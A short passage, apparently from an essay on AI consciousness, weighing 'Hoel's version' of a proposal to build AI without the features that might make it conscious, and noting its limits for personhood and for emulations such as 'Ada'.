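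Hoel's version is easier to defend because it leaves out, from the start, the features that might make an AI conscious. It still depends on the theories of consciousness being right, and it doesn't address the view that a being could be a person without feeling. It also wouldn't help with emulations, because an engineer who removed everything that might make Ada conscious would no longer be emulating Ada.
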